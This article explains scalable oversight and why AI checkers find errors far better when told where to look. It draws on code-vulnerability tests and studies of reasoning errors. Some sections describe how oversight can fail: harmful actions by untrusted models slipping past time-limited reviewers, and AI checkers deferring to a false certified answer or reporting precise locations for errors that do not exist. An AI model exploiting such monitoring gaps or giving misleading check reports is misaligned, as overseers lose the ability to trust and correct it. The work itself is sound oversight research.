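# Scalable oversight when the overseer must already know where the errors are

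## Judging an error and knowing where to look

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Many of its methods give part of the checking to a second AI system, and many rely on a person or an AI to find the errors. Those that rely on finding errors can fail when a checker recognizes an error every time someone points to it but misses the same error when reading alone.

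*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by the code-scanning company Semgrep, tested several AI models on a known security flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was shown only the function (a named block of code) that contains the flaw, it identified a central part of the flaw's mechanism in all eight runs. When it was given the whole file and asked to find the vulnerability, it succeeded in two of eight runs and named something else as the flaw in the other six. The model and the flaw were the same in both tests, and only the amount of surrounding code changed. However, eight runs is a small number, and Semgrep has a commercial interest in the result because its products help to narrow down where to look.

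### Why the overseer's ignorance matters

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task needs. Supervision here means the labels, reward signals and critiques a model learns from during training. The aim is to keep these reliable after models reach roughly human ability.

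Bowman and colleagues use medical advice as their running example, which they take from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, along with a great deal of debunked research and uninformed social media writing. A group of people with no medical training tries to get only sound advice from it, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. With a clinician present, the group would hardly need a special method, because the clinician could check the advice. The method is most useful when nobody present knows the answer, but it is also hardest to trust then, because Bowman and colleagues say the participants have no straightforward way to be certain that any of their decisions are correct.

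In one experiment, non-experts used an unreliable chat assistant to answer difficult exam questions and, with a five-minute limit, questions about a short story of about 5,000 words. They beat the assistant alone by about ten percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The story task resembles the problem of knowing where to look, because nobody can read the story properly in five minutes and the participants had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant parts. But the participants knew what to look for because they had a specific question to answer, whereas an overseer checking a finished piece of work for any error has no such guide.

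### Four tasks inside one word

"Checking" covers four tasks. Suppose an engineering report gives a bridge a load limit that is far too high. The first task is noticing that something is wrong, which a reader may do because the figure looks odd. Locating the error, which researchers call error localization, means finding the line where it entered, such as a conversion from pounds to kilograms on page 12. Explaining it means saying what is wrong with that line, in this case that the engineer multiplied where she should have divided. Repairing it means correcting the line and everything that depends on it.

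Anyone with an answer key can tell that a solution is wrong without reading the working or knowing where the error is. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, on its physics problems, simply comparing answers with the key would outscore most AI checkers at noticing errors while locating none. Locating errors is hard for people too. In a pilot for the same study, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step it was in.

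Errors are hard to locate partly because they often show up somewhere other than where they began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes steps in a chain of reasoning that look acceptable given everything before them and clash only with what comes next. A reader who stops at the clash has not found the step that caused it. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports a similar problem in medicine, where models checking clinical notes sometimes picked the sentence next to the one containing the error.

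Some errors involve no false statement. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that multiplies 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem never calls for. Every equation the model writes is true, and the mistake is in what it calculates. About two thirds of the failures in that study contained no false equation. A reader has to compare the working with the problem to see what went wrong.

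### Directed and undirected tests

In a directed test, the checker is told where to look or sees only the part that contains the error. In an undirected test, the checker sees the whole work and must decide where to look. Semgrep's single-function runs were directed, and its whole-file runs were much less so.

Tests can be more or less directed, though. A tester can name the right file out of thousands, the right function in the file, or the exact way the flaw works, and each more specific hint leaves less to search. Even a whole-file test is partly directed, because somebody has already chosen the file. But even with that help, in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), there were four target flaws that no model found.

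Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give the simplest explanation of why direction helps so much. Finding an error requires searching a whole solution for anything that might be wrong, while judging a proposed error requires settling only one narrow question. They found that the same model discriminated much better when judging a named error than when judging a whole mathematical solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares this to human refereeing, in which the referee first suspects a step and then checks whether the suspicion is right.

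Their version of a directed test also includes false pointers, so the model has to reject mistaken or trivial accusations as well as confirm serious ones. Without false pointers, the test would not measure false alarms, meaning reports of an error where there is none, and a checker that accepted every accusation would get a perfect score.

### Attention times detection

A little arithmetic makes the difference between the two kinds of test precise. Take an error at some place i in a piece of work. Let a(i) be the chance that the checker's attention goes to that place, and let d(i) be the chance that the checker detects the error once attention is there. Then:

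chance of catching the error at place i = a(i) × d(i)

A directed test sets a(i) to 1, so it measures d(i) and nothing else. An undirected test measures the product.

Suppose d is 0.9, an excellent score on a directed test. If the checker looks at the flaw 10% of the time (a = 0.1), it catches 9% of such errors (0.1 × 0.9). If it looks at the flaw 60% of the time, it catches 54%, with the same directed score. Improving the checker's judgement does little in the first case. Perfect detection would raise the catch rate only from 9% to 10%, while doubling a would raise it to 18%.

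Repeated review helps only if the reviewer looks in different places. Ten independent passes, each with a 9% chance of catching the error, would catch it about 61% of the time, but ten passes over the same wrong places would catch it no more often than one. In Semgrep's tests on the FreeBSD flaw, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the bug in all eight runs when given the whole file, although it recognized the nature of the bug in all eight runs when given only the function. Repeating the same whole-file prompt does not look like a promising way to fix this.

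Taking GPT-5.4's eight out of eight as d and its two out of eight as the product gives an a of about 0.25. This estimate relies on a simplification in the formula, that the model judges a function as well inside a long file as it does in isolation, which may not hold. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly older models on financial documents and found that they got much worse at finding errors as the documents grew longer. A drop like that could come from poorer attention, poorer detection or both. The gap between a directed and an undirected score is therefore good evidence that direction matters, but at best a rough measure of a(i).

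### Oversight as something with a price

For a human overseer, a(i) depends largely on time. A reviewer who has six minutes for code that takes an hour to read properly can reach about a tenth of it, which is the 9% case above. With the full hour, the same reviewer can read all of the code, and a(i) rises to 1 everywhere.

This is close to how Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thinks the whole subject should be framed. Shlegeris, who works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control, focuses on systems that take too many actions for people to examine each one fully, though people could understand any one of them with enough work. He considers this situation more central than the one usually discussed, in which humans could never understand the system's actions. In the situation he describes, oversight has a budget per action,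 and a good method gets more quality from the same human effort. Shlegeris thinks early dangerous models will probably be systems of this kind. He finds it implausible that a harmful action by such a model would escape detection if a project spent its entire budget on examining that action, but quite plausible that reviewers would miss it in the few minutes they would actually spend on it.

On this view, a pointer to the right place is valuable because it replaces an hour of reading with a few minutes of judging. Shlegeris concedes that some actions could be so subtle that examining them would take more resources than the whole project, which would make examining them impossible in practice.

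### A profession that has to choose where to look

Financial auditors have long worked under this constraint. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts present its finances fairly, but a large company has too many transactions to examine each one at a sensible cost. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, accepts the resulting uncertainty because the harm from a wrong conclusion seldom justifies the time and cost of examining everything. This is also a quality-for-effort argument. The standard adds that auditors often know that some balances are more likely to contain misstatements (wrong figures or disclosures, whether by mistake or fraud), but usually have no special knowledge about others that they still need to test.

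The same standard separates two sources of failure that correspond fairly well to a(i) and d(i). Sampling risk is the risk that the items an auditor examines lead to a different conclusion than all the items would. Nonsampling risk covers the rest, including the chance that an auditor examines a document and does not recognize the misstatement in it. It also covers choosing the wrong procedure, a problem that the AI examples leave out. An auditor who samples recorded sales, for example, will never find a sale that the company failed to record. For that error, a(i) is zero however large the sample, and the remedy is to sample from another source, such as shipping documents.

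Auditors combine their risks in what they call the audit risk model. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the parts. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's own safeguards. Control risk is the risk that those safeguards fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it as well. The standard describes audit risk as a function of these parts without printing an equation, but the usual teaching version multiplies them:

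audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Those definitions depend on what counts as "material". Under the UK Financial Reporting Council's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022), a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts.

Suppose an auditor puts the inherent risk for a company's inventory at 0.8 and the control risk at 0.5. The chance that the accounts contain a material misstatement is then 0.4. For audit risk to fall to 0.05, detection risk has to be 0.125, so the auditor's procedures must catch seven out of eight such misstatements. If the company's controls turn out to be worthless, control risk rises to 1, and the procedures must catch fifteen out of sixteen.

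Detection risk for a given misstatement is the probability that the auditor misses it, or 1 − a(i) × d(i). With d at 0.9, the auditor in the first case must examine the misstated item at least 97% of the time. In the second case, even an auditor who examines every item misses one misstatement in ten, which is more than the one in sixteen allowed, so the audit needs a better procedure or a better judge. *AS 1101* allows for both remedies, since it has auditors lower detection risk through the nature and timing of their procedures as well as the extent.

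The numbers in such an example are the auditor's judgements and can be wrong. But an auditor using the model must say where misstatements are likely before deciding how hard to look, and a checker who is given the faulty function in a test doesn't have to take that step.

### Weakness, test design or limit

It is unclear how much this should worry people who want to supervise AI systems, because the need for direction may be a passing weakness of particular models. Among the eight models that Yeadon and colleagues tested without an answer key, the weakest were barely better than chance at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, while the strongest, Anthropic's Fable 5, was far better. If models' ability to find errors improves that quickly, a gap measured in the spring of 2026 may be a poor guide to later models.

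The tests may also overstate or understate ability. In *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!*, Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2018) showed that some experiments in automated program repair, where software tries to correct bugs in other software, had inflated results. Those experiments assumed that the repair tool already knew which method (Java's term for a function) contained the bug. An undirected test can understate ability if it allows only one pass and one simple prompt, since a real overseer could divide the work into pieces or send several checkers. Results also depend on scoring. In seven of its eight whole-file runs on the FreeBSD flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 named the right function, but only after a wrong first answer. Semgrep recorded those runs as secondary findings, though a patient human reviewer might have called them successes.

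More troublingly, the need to know where to look may limit oversight itself. In an experiment, the person who says where to look knows where the error is. In real use, an overseer who could say where to look would already have done much of the work they wanted help with.

These explanations make different predictions. If the weakness is temporary, undirected scores should climb towards directed scores as models improve. If the test design causes the gap, a better search procedure should close most of it with the same model. If there is a real limit, the gap should persist, or reappear, when the work gets longer, when the error leaves no sign a reader could recognize, or when whoever produced the work has a reason to hide the error.

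## Experiments on finding and fixing errors in model reasoning

Large language models (LLMs) often write out their reasoning in steps before they answer. When models reread those steps to try to improve their answers to reasoning problems, they often changed right answers to wrong ones. To see which part failed, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, separately tested whether models could find errors and whether they could fix them.

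### BIG-Bench Mistake and backtracking

The BIG-Bench Mistake dataset contains 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning written by PaLM 2, a Google model. The five tasks are sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as they change places, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and matching nested brackets. In one example, the model drops "hypochlorite" at the fourth step while sorting four words. Annotators with no special expertise marked the first mistake in each piece, except in the bracket task, where a program did most of the marking. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, so there was little doubt about where the mistakes were.

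Five models then had to name the first faulty step or report that there was none. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct when it judged one step at a time and 39.8% when it gave a single verdict on the whole piece of reasoning. But models that gave more verdicts also reported more mistakes in sound reasoning.

To test how well a model fixes errors, Tyen and colleagues used a method called backtracking. PaLM 2 first writes a solution with its randomness turned off. The researchers supply the true location of the first mistake, and the program discards that step and everything after it. The model then rewrites the step with randomness turned on, making up to eight attempts to get something different from the original, and completes the solution with randomness off again. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure from randomly chosen locations.

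| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Nested brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Using the true error location fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as using a random location. But on every task, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong, so "can correct them" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. The losses in the last column come from solutions that had reached the right answer despite a mistake.

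Backtracking only requires a model to continue from the correct steps before an error, without explaining the faulty step or even reading it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, call the result "perhaps unsurprising", because this takes only the abilities needed to write a solution in the first place.

The benefit can be much smaller when a model gets the location only as a hint. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that knew only that its answer was wrong repaired 16.9% of its errors. With hints from an automatic detector about which words were suspect, it repaired 19.9%, close to the result with the true locations. One likely reason for the smaller benefit is that backtracking removes the faulty text, while a model given a hint still has to work out what to do about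 it.

Poor hints can make models worse at correcting their errors. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own guesses about where they had gone wrong on school maths problems. GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li states in the abstract that hints hurt all the models, but in the results table DeepSeek's model fixed 8 errors with hints and 5 without, out of only 30. Tyen and colleagues had earlier simulated hints of varying accuracy and found that on most tasks backtracking fixed more answers than it broke once the hints were right about 60 to 70% of the time. GPT-4's best score for finding mistakes was below that range.

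### Locating errors with the solution in hand

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether models that struggle to find errors unaided do better when given the correct solution to compare against. They used six models and two collections of incorrect maths solutions. On the easier, grade-school collection, GPT-4o identified the first wrong step in 54.5% of cases without the correct solution and 63.6% with it. On the harder collection, its accuracy rose from 39.3% to 43.7%, and no model reached 50% even with the correct solution. Random guessing would have scored about 18% on the easier collection and 10% on the harder one.

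Part of the difficulty is that the student and the reference can solve the same problem in different ways. In one example, the student takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference takes three steps and never uses x, so there is little to compare line by line. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first use the reference to correct the student's solution with as few changes as possible, then look for the error using the corrected copy. This raised GPT-4o's score on the harder collection to 49.4%, and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 39.5% to 47.9%.

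In this method, the repair comes first and helps to reveal the error's location. Similarly, *RepoDebug* (2025) describes models that sometimes fixed a bug in code correctly while naming the wrong line, and that often changed unrelated code as well. A model can evidently fix an error without being able to report where it was. Such a repair is of limited use to an overseer who wants to know what went wrong.

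The corrected copy lowered the score of Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for maths problems. On the easier collection, it scored 45.0% with no reference, 30.4% with the reference and 19.1% with its own corrected copy. It often left the student's first mistake in place and changed the later steps to reach the answer it had been given. Across all the models, whether a model could solve a problem barely predicted whether it could find the student's error.

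### Checking reasoning with a certified answer

Every solution in those collections contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues mixed sound and flawed solutions and asked whether knowing the right answer helps a model check the reasoning or only lets it see that the conclusion is wrong.

Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, producing 237 solutions in numbered steps. All the errors were the models' own. In the final labels, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained a false step.

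Eight checking models read these solutions with increasing amounts of information. In the blind condition, they saw only the problem and the solution. In the next condition, they also saw the reference answer, labeled as unverified. In another, they saw the same answer certified as correct, with a warning that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. In a further condition, each model gave its blind verdict first, then saw the certified answer and could revise that verdict.

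The main score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of flawed solutions flagged + share of sound solutions passed) / 2

A checker that flags every solution gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed solutions, more than any other checker, but passed only 8% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was 0.525.

Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 in the blind condition to 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified one. The gain in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong answer, where the share that checkers flagged rose by 0.299. Among solutions with a correct answer but a false step, the share flagged fell by 0.083 (95% confidence interval for the change: −0.196 to +0.030), so there is no evidence that the certified answer helped there. That estimate is imprecise because there were only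 24 such solutions, and in most of them the false step did not affect the answer.

The certified answer also made a weak checker look strong. Qwen3-32B scored 0.528 in the blind condition, barely better than guessing. With the certified answer, it flagged 96% of the solutions with wrong answers, compared with 99% for Fable 5, the best blind checker.

The share of flawed solutions in which the checker named the first false step (exact localization) rose only from 0.261 to 0.379. Checkers with the certified answer missed fewer flawed solutions entirely (17%, down from 38%), but placed more of their flags after the true first error (35%, up from 21%). This pattern is consistent with working backwards from the conclusion, although the experiment cannot confirm that they did so.

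### Swapping the certificate

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from those with right answers in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they kept the solution the same and changed only the certificate. Seven of the eight checkers took part.

The experiment used 82 solutions that had a wrong final answer. Each checker read each solution twice with the same instructions, first with the true answer certified as correct and then with the solution's own wrong answer certified instead. Flagging fell by 65.9 percentage points when the wrong answer was certified. It was also 38.9 points lower than in the blind condition, where no answer was certified.

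In 177 cases, a checker reading blind had already named the exact step with the error. The checker passed the solution in only 2 of those cases when it saw the true certificate, but in 98 when it saw the false certificate that agreed with the solution.

The reverse test used 50 sound solutions, and the certified answer was a wrong one that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 new flags (83%), the checker blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, even though the labels showed no error. A human overseer reading such a report would get a specific location for an error that did not exist.

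Stronger checkers were no less vulnerable to the false certificate. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of wrong-answer solutions when blind but only 19.2% when given the certificate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

As Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge, relying on a certificate is reasonable if the certificate is reliable. But the score then mixes two abilities, and an overseer facing a new problem has no certified answer to supply. And of the 99 exam questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a published reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

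Checkers given a hint of this kind can infer the verdict from it instead of checking the solution. Asking for a verdict before revealing the answer helps somewhat, and exact localization in that condition reached 0.418, the highest in the study. But once checkers saw the answer, they flagged 94% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, and only 18% of those that had a correct answer but contained a false step.

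### What counts as the location of an error

Some of the low localization scores may reflect uncertainty about the right location. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, six annotators read 18 physics solutions. Their agreement on the location was 43%, rising to 64% when a difference of one step was allowed. In the main study, physicists and a separate pair of AI models labelled the solutions independently. When both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time. Agreement on where a physics derivation first goes wrong can be lower than agreement on a dropped word in a sorting puzzle, which is almost perfect.

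They may also be looking for different things. Yeadon and colleagues define the error's location as the earliest false statement, even if the solution later repairs it. Their instructions to annotators give an example in which a body falls from height R. The solution has 2R at step 2 and uses it consistently, but a separate mistake at step 7 determines the final answer. Under their rule the location is step 2, but someone who wants to know why the answer is wrong would probably choose step 7.

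Another candidate is the step where the problem first becomes visible. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes a tool for diagnosing failures in AI coding agents. It reports that when the mistake was in the agent's plan, the tool often picked the step where the flawed plan first showed up in the code. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* handles this by separating the search for a suspicious step from the search for its source.

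Some failures may not come from a single step. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied AI agents doing long tasks in software engineering, computer use and science. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and took the agent off any path that could still solve the task. With this stricter definition, two annotators agreed fairly well on the first mistake (a score of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point because the failure built up gradually.

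Ambiguity explains only part of the models' difficulty. On the 19 physics solutions where the physicists, the AI annotators and the final labels all chose the same step, blind checkers still named it only 38% of the time. These errors are probably clearer than average, so perfect labels might not raise the score on the full set to 38%.

The checkers usually weren't close to the labelled step either. When Yeadon and colleagues accepted answers within one step of the label, random guessing gained more than the checkers did. Chance may also explain some of the gain Rahman and colleagues found for GPT-5.5, whose score on software runs rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when they accepted answers within three steps. Those runs average 28 steps, so accepting three steps on either side creates a seven-step window that covers a quarter of a typical run.

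How precisely an error must be located depends on how the location will be used. Backtracking works from any point before the first error; restarting too early only discards some correct steps, while restarting too late keeps the error. Samanta and colleagues found that models were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer when they restarted from an error-free beginning. But a person deciding whether to trust a bridge calculation needs to know which line is wrong and why.

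### A model's own errors and other people's

Models also treat an error differently depending on who appears to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate after its own error / success rate after the user's error)

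A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of recovering from errors drops when the errors are its own rather than a user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of a user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that lacked the extra training "reasoning models" get in working through a problem at length, and it appeared even on trivial questions. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot.

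The models were evidently able to correct the error, since adding the word "Wait" after it reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which usually show polished answers and rarely show a writer noticing a mistake. Further training of one small model on 5,306 examples rich in self-correction reduced its blind spot by 76%.

But these errors were planted, and the effect is much smaller for errors that models make naturally. When Tsui showed models their own natural errors as if a user had written them, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest, in which case changing the apparent author would not help.

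Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar effect by copying a wrong claim out of a model's reasoning and presenting it as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 experiments, the best of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B went from rejecting none of the wrong claims in maths problems to rejecting 87%. However, each experiment used only 30 problems, and copying out the claim also shows the model where to look, so this is partly a directed test. In a follow-up with one model, setting the claim apart without changing its apparent source produced some of the gain, and changing the source produced more, which suggests that both matter.

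Chen and colleagues also noticed that models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. That may satisfy someone who only wants the answer, but the reasoning an overseer reads would still contain the error, with nothing to mark it.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, give some reason to doubt that having one model review another's work is enough. They asked people and models to answer questions and then revise their answers with no new information. On multiple-choice maths, people improved from 83% to 88% on average, while GPT-4o fell from 80.1% to 78.7% and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, from 94.8% to 95.3%. Most models did no better when revising other models' answers. DeepSeek-R1 was the only broadly effective reviser on the maths questions, and it helped most when the original answers came from a much weaker model, so it may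 have been replacing worse answers with its own.

False alarms are a large part of the problem. In Samanta and colleagues' study, models checked their own work once per round and revised whatever they flagged. These revisions made 10.9% of the correct answers wrong and fixed only 6.2% of the incorrect ones.

### Whether the gap is closing

Stronger models find more errors in short pieces of reasoning, and Fable 5 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.844 in the blind physics test. Samanta and colleagues also found that larger models located their own mistakes more precisely, especially when they had written their reasoning as separate, complete steps. In that format, 60 to 80% of the locations they named were early enough that everything before them was free of errors, compared with 30 to 45% for ordinary continuous reasoning. But the study used the consensus of three other models as its standard,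 so these figures are better for comparing the two formats than for judging the models' accuracy.

Models still find it harder to identify the first error than to judge individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the work of AI agents that use tools, the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

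Errors are much harder to find in longer work. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in agents' runs. The best score was 63.2% on science tasks, which average 10 steps, but only 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use, where runs average about 30 steps and can reach 200. Noticing that a run had failed was easier, but the models were unreliable in different ways. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed software runs and Claude Opus 4.6 only 32%, but about two in five of GPT-5.5's alarms were false.

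Errors are also harder to identify when the same piece of work contains several. *Why, Where, How* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the types of error in 549 faulty database queries. It named them exactly in 52.7% of queries with one error and 8.8% of queries with two. If the model had the same, independent chance of naming each error, the second figure would be about 28% (0.527 × 0.527). The model reported 726 errors in total, but the queries contained 1,160. An overseer who fixes the one error a model reports could easily assume the work is now sound.

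The gap between finding and fixing therefore seems to be narrowing for short, self-contained reasoning, and reasoning models have largely lost the blind spot for their own planted errors. On long tasks, models in the 2026 evidence still found only a minority of first mistakes, although Rahman and colleagues did not test Fable 5. Few studies measure finding and fixing in the same model on the same errors, so it is hard to be more exact. A rising score for finding errors does not by itself show that the gap has closed, because the model may also have become better at fixing them.

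Some evidence suggests that models can learn to locate errors. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on agents' runs with every step labelled correct or incorrect. Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger general-purpose models, including in scientific work that it had never seen in training. In a test of computer use, Scout chose among several attempts at each task, and its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices. But people had already located the errors in the 1,904 runs Scout learned from, and this kind of training is possible only for work that people can still check.

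## The 2026 dispute over which models can find software flaws

In the experiments on model reasoning, someone had already marked the errors. Security researchers rarely have such marks to work from, because the flaws most worth finding are ones nobody has noticed. In April 2026 a public argument began over whether small, cheap models could match the best models at finding such flaws. Much of the argument was about how much the testers had told the models about where to look.

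### How Anthropic's model chose where to look

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. These included a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and the FreeBSD flaw from Semgrep's tests, which was 17 years old.

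Anthropic's staff chose a program and asked Claude to rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. The staff then started many copies of Mythos, each with a short instruction to find a vulnerability and one file to concentrate on, beginning with the highest-rated files. Each copy could read the code, run the program and test its suspicions. Afterwards, another copy of Mythos read each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and important.

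So the model did rank the files itself. People chose the program and suggested that it contained a flaw, which is much less help than telling the model where the flaw was.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Someone who already knew where to look might have paid about $50 instead of paying for the whole search.

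### Eight out of eight

AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding and fixing security flaws, replied within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued that the system around a model matters more than the model. He gave eight small or cheap models the function that contains the FreeBSD flaw, told them that it handles data from the network, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (words or parts of words).

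The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Fort gave the models the relevant code and a hint about which behavior to consider, but only one of eight worked out the whole flaw, and another came close. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, described the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort acknowledges that the models' results with this much help are an upper bound on what they would achieve starting from a full codebase.

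After Fort published these results, a reader reported that one of the models still flagged a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the developers had fixed it. Fort then ran six models three times each on the flawed version and on the corrected one. The models reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed version, but also in 12 of the 18 on the corrected version. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

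Three of the six models raised a false alarm on every run, so their perfect scores on the flawed version are weak evidence that they understood it. Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right every time on both versions. Fort responded that the rest of the system has to catch these false alarms, because a tool that raised so many would overwhelm the people who maintain the software.

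### Three levels of direction

Semgrep published its tests ten days after the Mythos announcement. Together with AISLE's, they cover three levels of direction:

- **Whole file.** The model gets thousands of lines of code and has to decide which part to suspect.
- **Function.** The model gets only the block of code that contains the flaw.
- **Function plus context.** The model also learns where the data comes from, or gets a hint about what kind of problem to consider.

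Semgrep ran each of five models eight times at each of the first two levels. The table counts the runs in which a model's main finding was at least partly the right flaw.

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
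| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | unclear |

The last entry is unclear because Semgrep's run-by-run results credit DeepSeek R1 with four successes and its written summary credits it with none.

Across all five models, only 3 of the 80 whole-file runs succeeded, compared with 31 of the 40 function runs on the OpenBSD flaw alone. Claude Opus 4.6 missed that flaw in all eight whole-file runs but gave substantially correct answers in all eight function runs. The flaw depends on three conditions, and Opus identified all three in only one of those function runs and two in the other seven.

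Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the OpenBSD flaw even when given only the relevant function. In the attention-times-detection formula, its detection rate for that flaw was close to zero, so directing its attention made no difference.

The whole-file results look better for a reviewer who reads past the first finding. Qwen 3.6 Plus mentioned the right OpenBSD function in all eight runs, though usually after naming something else as the main problem. On FreeBSD it mentioned the right function only once. Opus never mentioned the right function on OpenBSD but did so seven times on FreeBSD. A reviewer who ran both models and read every finding would have come across the right function for both flaws. Semgrep concludes that using different models matters more than people might expect.

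Semgrep's instruction to "find the vulnerability" also revealed to the models that there was one. Semgrep reported no runs on corrected code, so its results don't measure how often the same models would have raised a false alarm.

### Scanning everything

In its best argument, AISLE grants that its first test gave the models a lot of help. But if a cheap model can judge a function well, nobody has to guess which function to show it, because it can read them all. Fort compares this to detective work, where a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere will find more than a brilliant one who has to choose where to search.

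AISLE then built a scanner to test this, which Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes. It goes through every file in three steps:

1. A cheap model writes a short briefing on the file, including where outside data enters.
2. The model looks for flaws with the briefing in hand.
3. Several rounds of review, also by cheap models, try to reject mistaken findings.

The briefing replaces a step that Fort did by hand in AISLE's first test, when he told the models where the function's data came from.

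Fort first ran the scanner on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, three times with each of six models. It found the flaw in 13 of the 18 runs. On the corrected file, it wrongly reported the flaw in one of 18 runs. This count excludes false alarms about other flaws.

With the scanner, GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, compared with only two of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs. This is some of the best evidence that a better search procedure can close part of the gap between directed and undirected tests without a better model. But three runs are very few. Fort also knew about the flaw when he tested the scanner, and the scanner's instructions focus on the broad class of flaws that includes it. The scoring may have been more generous than Semgrep's too, because the scanner can report several findings per file and Semgrep counted only the main one.

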